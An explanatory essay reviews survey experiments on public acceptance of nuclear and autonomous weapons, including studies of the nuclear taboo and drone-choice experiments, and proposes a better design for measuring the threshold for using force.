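Some political scientists think no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 because of a taboo, meaning a prohibition so strong that people obey it without weighing costs and benefits. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this idea with a survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* and found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Respondents cared most about military usefulness.

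In one of the study's scenarios, the enemy was an al-Qaeda affiliate that could not retaliate with a nuclear attack. Respondents preferred a nuclear strike to a conventional one if the nuclear strike was more likely to work. Those who objected mostly feared that the United States would set a precedent and one day suffer a nuclear strike itself. In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino found that a majority of Americans would back a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

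These findings suggest that the public would be more willing to accept a cleaner nuclear weapon, because people who judge a weapon by its results should think better of it when the results improve.

### Six weapons and one factory

In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) found much stronger resistance. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was fighting China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea. In the scenario, the United States was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for enemy warships.

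Each respondent judged 20 possible strikes, arranged in ten pairs. The survey software varied four features at random:

- The factory was Chinese or Russian.
- The weapon was nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster, conventional or cyber.
- The chance of destroying the factory was 65% or 95%.
- The strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people.

Because these features varied independently, the nuclear and conventional strikes differed, on average, only in the weapon. Respondents rated each strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), then picked one strike from each pair.

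Participants chose the nuclear strikes 32.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they hadn't cared about the type of weapon. When a nuclear strike had a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one had a 65% chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time.

Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties influenced people most, followed by the type of weapon. Respondents gave the same order when asked directly, with 71.4% calling the number of casualties very important and 57.6% saying so of the weapon. In their ratings, however, the type of weapon had the larger effect. Replacing a conventional weapon with a nuclear one lowered approval by 0.91 points on average, while raising the toll from "some" people to "a massive amount" lowered it by 0.57. Raising the chance of success from 65% to 95% increased approval by 0.18 points.

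The table shows the average approval implied by the study's statistical model for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success.

| Weapon | Kills "some" | Kills "many" | Kills "a massive amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.06 | 2.55 | 2.19 |
| Conventional | 2.90 | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Cluster | 2.67 | 2.28 | 1.97 |
| Chemical | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| Biological | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
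| Nuclear | 1.78 | 1.63 | 1.48 |

In this experiment, a strike described as "nuclear" that killed "some" people scored lower than a conventional strike that killed "a massive amount", even though these were the lowest and highest death tolls tested.

Lowering the death toll also raised approval of nuclear strikes by only 0.30 points, compared with 0.72 for conventional strikes. One reason may be that the nuclear ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. Another is that respondents may not have believed the descriptions. When told that a weapon will kill "many" people, they may picture a hundred thousand deaths if it is nuclear and a few hundred if it is a conventional missile. Some of the apparent dislike of nuclear weapons could then be concern about deaths. Allison and colleagues used words instead of numbers because governments rarely know the exact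 toll in advance and because large figures can numb people. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment can't separate dislike of the weapon from concern about deaths. The descriptions also referred to "people", not civilians, and some of the people in a weapons factory might be soldiers.

Fear of retaliation doesn't explain the ranking well. About 87% of respondents expected China to answer a conventional strike with a significant counterattack, and nearly 88% expected one after a chemical strike. More people expected a counterattack after a biological strike than after a nuclear one, though respondents disliked the nuclear strike more. But the survey did not ask how destructive the counterattack would be, and a nuclear counterattack would be much worse than a conventional one.

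The public's categories also don't match the record of harm very closely. Respondents treated cluster munitions more like ordinary weapons than like chemical ones, and fewer than a third strongly supported banning them, despite the heavy civilian casualties these weapons caused in Iraq in 2003. The order at the bottom of the table is uncertain too. Smetana and colleagues found in 2023 that Americans disliked chemical weapons even more than nuclear ones, perhaps because they associated them with "rogue" states.

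### Why the nuclear experiments disagree

The enemy in *Too brutal for war* was China or Russia, either of which, unlike the al-Qaeda affiliate, could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Respondents in the newer study could also compare the nuclear weapon with five other kinds, whereas many earlier experiments offered one conventional alternative or none. People may be more willing to tolerate a nuclear strike when they see few alternatives.

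Joshua Schwartz's experiments in the United States and India fit the idea that the enemy's identity affects support for nuclear use. He reports in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of respondents supported it in scenarios such as a war with Iran or an attack on a terrorist group's deeply buried atomic weapons laboratory. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. Support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack instead of the respondent's own government.

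Americans seem to dislike nuclear weapons as a class, but a large minority or even a majority will set that dislike aside if the enemy can't strike back and a nuclear weapon seems likely to have an advantage over conventional ones. No single one of these studies is therefore the true measure of the nuclear taboo.

### What a neutron bomb would face today

None of these experiments described a neutron bomb, but they give some idea of how the public would receive one. If a government said that its new nuclear warhead would cause "some" deaths instead of a "massive" death toll, the ratings in the table suggest that the public would rate it about a third of a point higher than an older nuclear warhead, but still lower than a conventional missile that killed far more people. This makes the protests of 1977 less puzzling, since people who heard that the bomb would spare civilians also heard that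 it was nuclear.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which a nuclear strike that would kill thousands gained support when it appeared beside one that would kill millions, and people came to see it as the lesser evil. Opponents of nuclear weapons also became more accepting of their use as the number of American troops likely to die rose. A government promoting a neutron bomb would therefore want the public to compare it with a larger warhead or with heavy battlefield losses, while its critics would prefer a comparison with a guided conventional missile. The Pentagon and its critics argued over this choice of comparison in the 1970s. The critics' case is stronger now, because guided weapons are common and most people have seen what they can do.

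In the United States, Britain, France and Israel, public support for using nuclear weapons falls as the expected number of civilian deaths rises. A low expected toll might therefore tip opinion in favor of use where people are already closely divided, as in Schwartz's scenarios, but it would probably not create enough support for using nuclear weapons against Russia.

Low yield may also fail to keep a nuclear war small. *Testing the Firebreak* (2026) presented people in India and Pakistan with a crisis involving low-yield nuclear weapons. Both publics were substantially willing to answer a low-yield strike with nuclear weapons, and to use them first. Vivid information about nuclear effects reduced the desire for retaliation among people who strongly favored their own nation. To find out how much yield itself matters, researchers would need to vary the size of the warhead while keeping the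 target and the number of deaths the same. They would also need to vary how the victims die, because a weapon that kills by radiation might repel people even if it kills very few.

### What people tell pollsters about autonomous weapons

The level of opposition to autonomous weapons in surveys depends on the question. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports a December 2020 Ipsos poll in which 62% of respondents across 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants to ban such weapons, paid for the poll. Among the opponents, 66% said letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about technical failures.

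A 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults found opinion more closely divided. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for military use and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% in a scenario where another country was developing them.

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The lowest-rated use in every country was a system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

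These three surveys covered different things, so their results don't necessarily show that opposition has faded. Ipsos asked about using weapons that choose their own targets, Gallup about developing a much broader group of weapons, and Jungherr and colleagues about what they described as a defense system, which would destroy "enemy units". The last description leaves out the possibility of attacking first or hitting civilians.

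The nine-country survey is more useful for understanding people's reasons. Believing that AI benefits society predicted support for the fully autonomous system about four times as strongly as moral objections to lethal autonomy predicted opposition. People who thought AI was riskier were slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may expect rival states to build it anyway, which would fit the jump in the Gallup poll. These are correlations, so they can't show what would change anyone's mind.

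### A drone that makes fewer mistakes

Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested directly whether sparing civilians changes people's minds. In June 2022, for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, they gave 999 Americans a story about a United Nations force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had found a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could send either a drone whose human pilot would decide what to hit or one whose computer program would decide what to hit after someone activated it.

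Both drones would keep the UN troops out of danger, so the experiment held operator safety constant. It varied what respondents read about the risk that each drone would mistake civilians for insurgents. One group read nothing about the relative risk. Others read that data from previous operations showed the risk was equal, or that it was either modestly higher or much higher for the piloted drone.

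Only 7% of participants who were given no information about the risk preferred the autonomous drone. The study reports the differences between groups as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the number of people who make it divided by the number who don't, so if 20 people out of 100 choose the autonomous drone, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups, and a ratio of 2 means they are twice as high in the first group as in the second.

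Each odds ratio in the table compares a group with the one in the row above. The last three percentages are calculated from the 7% and the odds ratios.

| Stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Odds ratio | Prefer the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.01 | About 13% |
| Modestly lower for the autonomous drone | 10.24 | About 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 1.24 | About 66% |

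The share of people who chose the autonomous drone rose from about 13% to about 61%, a large change for one piece of information. The odds ratio was 10.24, but the share itself rose less than fivefold. The difference at the last step, from a modest advantage to a large one, was not statistically significant.

So a lower risk to civilians can overcome people's usual dislike of autonomous weapons, at least when they must choose between two drones. Respondents seem to have cared much more about which drone was safer than about how much safer it was. A government might therefore gain most of the public support that greater safety brings by claiming a small advantage. About a third of respondents still chose the human-piloted drone when the autonomous one was much safer, and many of them probably objected for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

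The 7% figure can also overstate how much people dislike the weapon. If two drones seem otherwise identical, someone who only slightly prefers a human pilot will choose the human pilot. If nearly everyone had such a slight preference, the result would look like near-universal revulsion. Opinion shifted quickly, which suggests that the preference was quite weak for about half of the respondents. Resistance to nuclear weapons was stronger, since most people rejected them even when doing so lowered the chance of success by 30 points.

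Respondents also had to take the risk figures on trust. Nobody has published field data that compare autonomous drones with piloted ones in this way. If a real government made such a claim, opponents would challenge it, and pictures of a strike gone wrong might cast doubt on it.

### Errors, blame and dignity

Some, but not all, of the initial dislike came from an assumption that computers make more mistakes. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked another 300 Americans to guess the risk of misidentification in the same story. The average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But people who guessed that the risks were roughly equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, as did most participants in the main experiment who were told the risks were equal.

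Another possible explanation is responsibility. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that it may be impossible to hold anyone accountable when a machine kills the wrong person. One group in the main experiment read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful deaths. This reassurance made no significant difference. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone a person chose.

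Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022) had found something similar in an experiment where Americans read about strikes that killed civilians. The more autonomous the weapon was, the less respondents approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it. They blamed the commanders and operators just as much at every level of autonomy. Because respondents judged a strike rather than choosing between two weapons, the experiment is better evidence that autonomy makes a strike less acceptable when the harm is the same.

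Philosophers and campaigners often argue that death by algorithm violates human dignity, because a machine can't understand what it means to take a life. A month after the main experiment, 836 of its participants answered questions about this, including one about a machine that executes prisoners. Those who cared more about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, except among people who had read that it was safer for civilians. In the survey of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a person and being killed by a computer program, although 41% thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. Ordinary people who feel that something is wrong with the weapon may just not describe it in terms of dignity, like the respondent who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

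The larger survey also covered whether leaders would feel less restrained in using force if they had autonomous drones, which is the main concern behind the easier-wars argument. People's answers did not significantly predict which drone they chose. Their choice was instead predicted by whether they thought the autonomous drone would make fewer mistakes, was more likely to succeed, and was the more ethical way to kill. That analysis used only about 160 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the results show no sign that the public rejects autonomous weapons because it fears more wars.

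### When a moral conviction can change

Charli Carpenter found in 2013 that about 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. An analysis in Good Authority of written answers from 1,000 Americans found that supporters mostly hoped to save American lives. Few mentioned foreign civilians, and almost nobody suggested that the weapons might reduce war crimes, the benefit Ronald Arkin had proposed.

Michael Horowitz then tested how firm this opposition was by having people read that the weapons were more effective or would protect American troops. Support rose, and Horowitz concluded in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that "context matters". His experiment did not test whether the safety of foreign civilians would have the same effect. *Algorithmic Aversion?* answered that question six years later with its risk figures.

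Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, explain why a deeply moral opinion can still change. They distinguish four kinds of reasoning, based on whether people hold their view as a moral conviction and whether their concern is the nature of the weapon or its results. A person who believes that machines must never decide to kill has a moral conviction about the nature of the weapon, and better software won't satisfy them. A person who believes just as strongly that autonomous weapons are wrong because they will kill innocent people might come to support them if the weapons killed fewer.

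Using two large American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction about autonomous weapons was common, that opponents had a variety of reasons, and that some attitudes depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. A poll in which most people call the weapons immoral therefore doesn't show how many of them would change their minds. Campaigners for a treaty who argue that the weapons are inaccurate may win over many people now, but those people will have a reason to switch sides if the technology improves.

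In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets affected people similarly in all four countries. Overall support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three.

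The experiment also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, and this made no significant difference. That removes one doubt about the earlier results, that people might have been unusually willing to use a new weapon on terrorists. In the nuclear experiments, by contrast, support appears to depend on whom the strike would hit. A likely reason for the difference is that using an autonomous drone doesn't provoke nuclear retaliation.

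### Choosing a strike is not the same as approving of it

Most of the notable results in these experiments come from forced choices, which can't show whether people would support more strikes. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, respondents could at first answer that they wanted neither drone, but the survey then required those people to pick one, and the main results include their picks. The results therefore count someone who thought the commander should leave the village alone as a supporter of one drone or the other.

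In a hypothetical group of 100 people who know nothing about the relative risk of the two drones, 40 want the commander to attack and 60 don't. Asked to choose a drone, 93 pick the piloted one. They then learn that the autonomous drone is less likely to hit civilians, and 61 choose it. The number who want the commander to attack may still be 40, or it may have risen to 55 because the lower risk to civilians removed some people's reason for opposing the strike. Precision has made force more acceptable only if that number rose, and the choice between drones doesn't show whether it did.

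*Too brutal for war* measured both choice and approval, and the results differed widely. Respondents had to choose one strike from every pair, so they chose half of all strikes, but they approved of only about 23%. Even among strikes that would kill just "some" people, only 31.5% won approval. Most of the time, then, people were picking the less objectionable of two attacks they didn't approve of.

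The lesser-evil effect in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* shows that having to compare strikes can also change what people are willing to accept. A survey that asks people to compare a discriminating weapon with a crude one may therefore create some of the approval it records. The effect isn't confined to surveys, because leaders and their advisers sometimes choose from a list of strike options too. But their list can include waiting, and a survey that omits this leaves out the option that matters most to anyone worried about wars becoming too easy to start.

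The approval ratings are less affected by this problem. In *Too brutal for war*, they fell as the death toll rose, which supports the 2013 drone experiment's finding that people approve more of strikes that spare civilians. But a higher rating for one strike doesn't show how weak a reason people would accept for an attack. The threshold for using force concerns that reason, and each of these experiments gave all its respondents the same reason.

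### How to test the threshold directly

A better experiment would vary the reason for attacking. Each respondent would learn that their country has one particular weapon available, and would then consider a series of possible targets. The targets would range widely in how many people each is likely to kill if nobody stops it. For each target, the respondent could attack, keep watching, attempt an arrest or do nothing. Different respondents would have different weapons, and nobody would compare two weapons, so no weapon could gain support just by looking better than another. Researchers have already built an online wargame on a similar principle, in which only some players have precise low-yield nuclear weapons.

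The threshold is then the level of danger at which half of the respondents would attack. Suppose an ordinary drone is expected to kill four civilians per strike, and half of the respondents given it would attack a target likely to kill 20 people. They are requiring five lives saved for each civilian killed. If a more precise drone is expected to kill two civilians, the same standard would lower the threshold to 10, solely because the strike does less harm. If the threshold fell to six, respondents would be requiring only three lives saved for each civilian killed. Precision would then have made them less strict as well as making the weapon less harmful, which is what critics of easy force fear.

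The same answers would show how the better drone affects total harm. If people would attack six of 20 targets with the ordinary drone, they would expect to kill 24 civilians. With the better drone, they could attack 12 targets before reaching that number. If they chose to attack 10, that would suggest that precision saves lives overall, while choosing 15 would suggest the reverse.

To separate the effect of precision from what comes along with it, the researchers could independently vary the expected civilian deaths, whether a person or a computer selects the target, and whether the attacker's own troops are at risk. Two versions of each would make eight groups. Because every group would help measure all three effects, the survey would not need to be eight times as large. A nuclear version could keep the target and the expected deaths the same and change only whether the warhead is conventional,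 an ordinary nuclear one or a neutron bomb. The researchers should give the deaths as numbers and afterwards ask respondents how many they really expected, to learn whether people who read "nuclear" had assumed a higher toll than the one stated.

Some respondents should also learn partway through that one of their strikes has killed more civilians than expected. If precision makes people less forgiving of mistakes, those with the more precise drone should become more reluctant to approve the next attack. Earlier experiments measured disappointment after a single strike, so they couldn't show whether it leads to restraint in later decisions.

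Finally, the experiment should include officers, legislators and officials as well as the public. There is some evidence that the public influences them. Allison and colleagues cite studies in which politicians changed their views on international issues after seeing opinion polls, and in which public resistance made officers wary of recommending force. But people who know they might one day order the use of force may set a different threshold for it than the public does.
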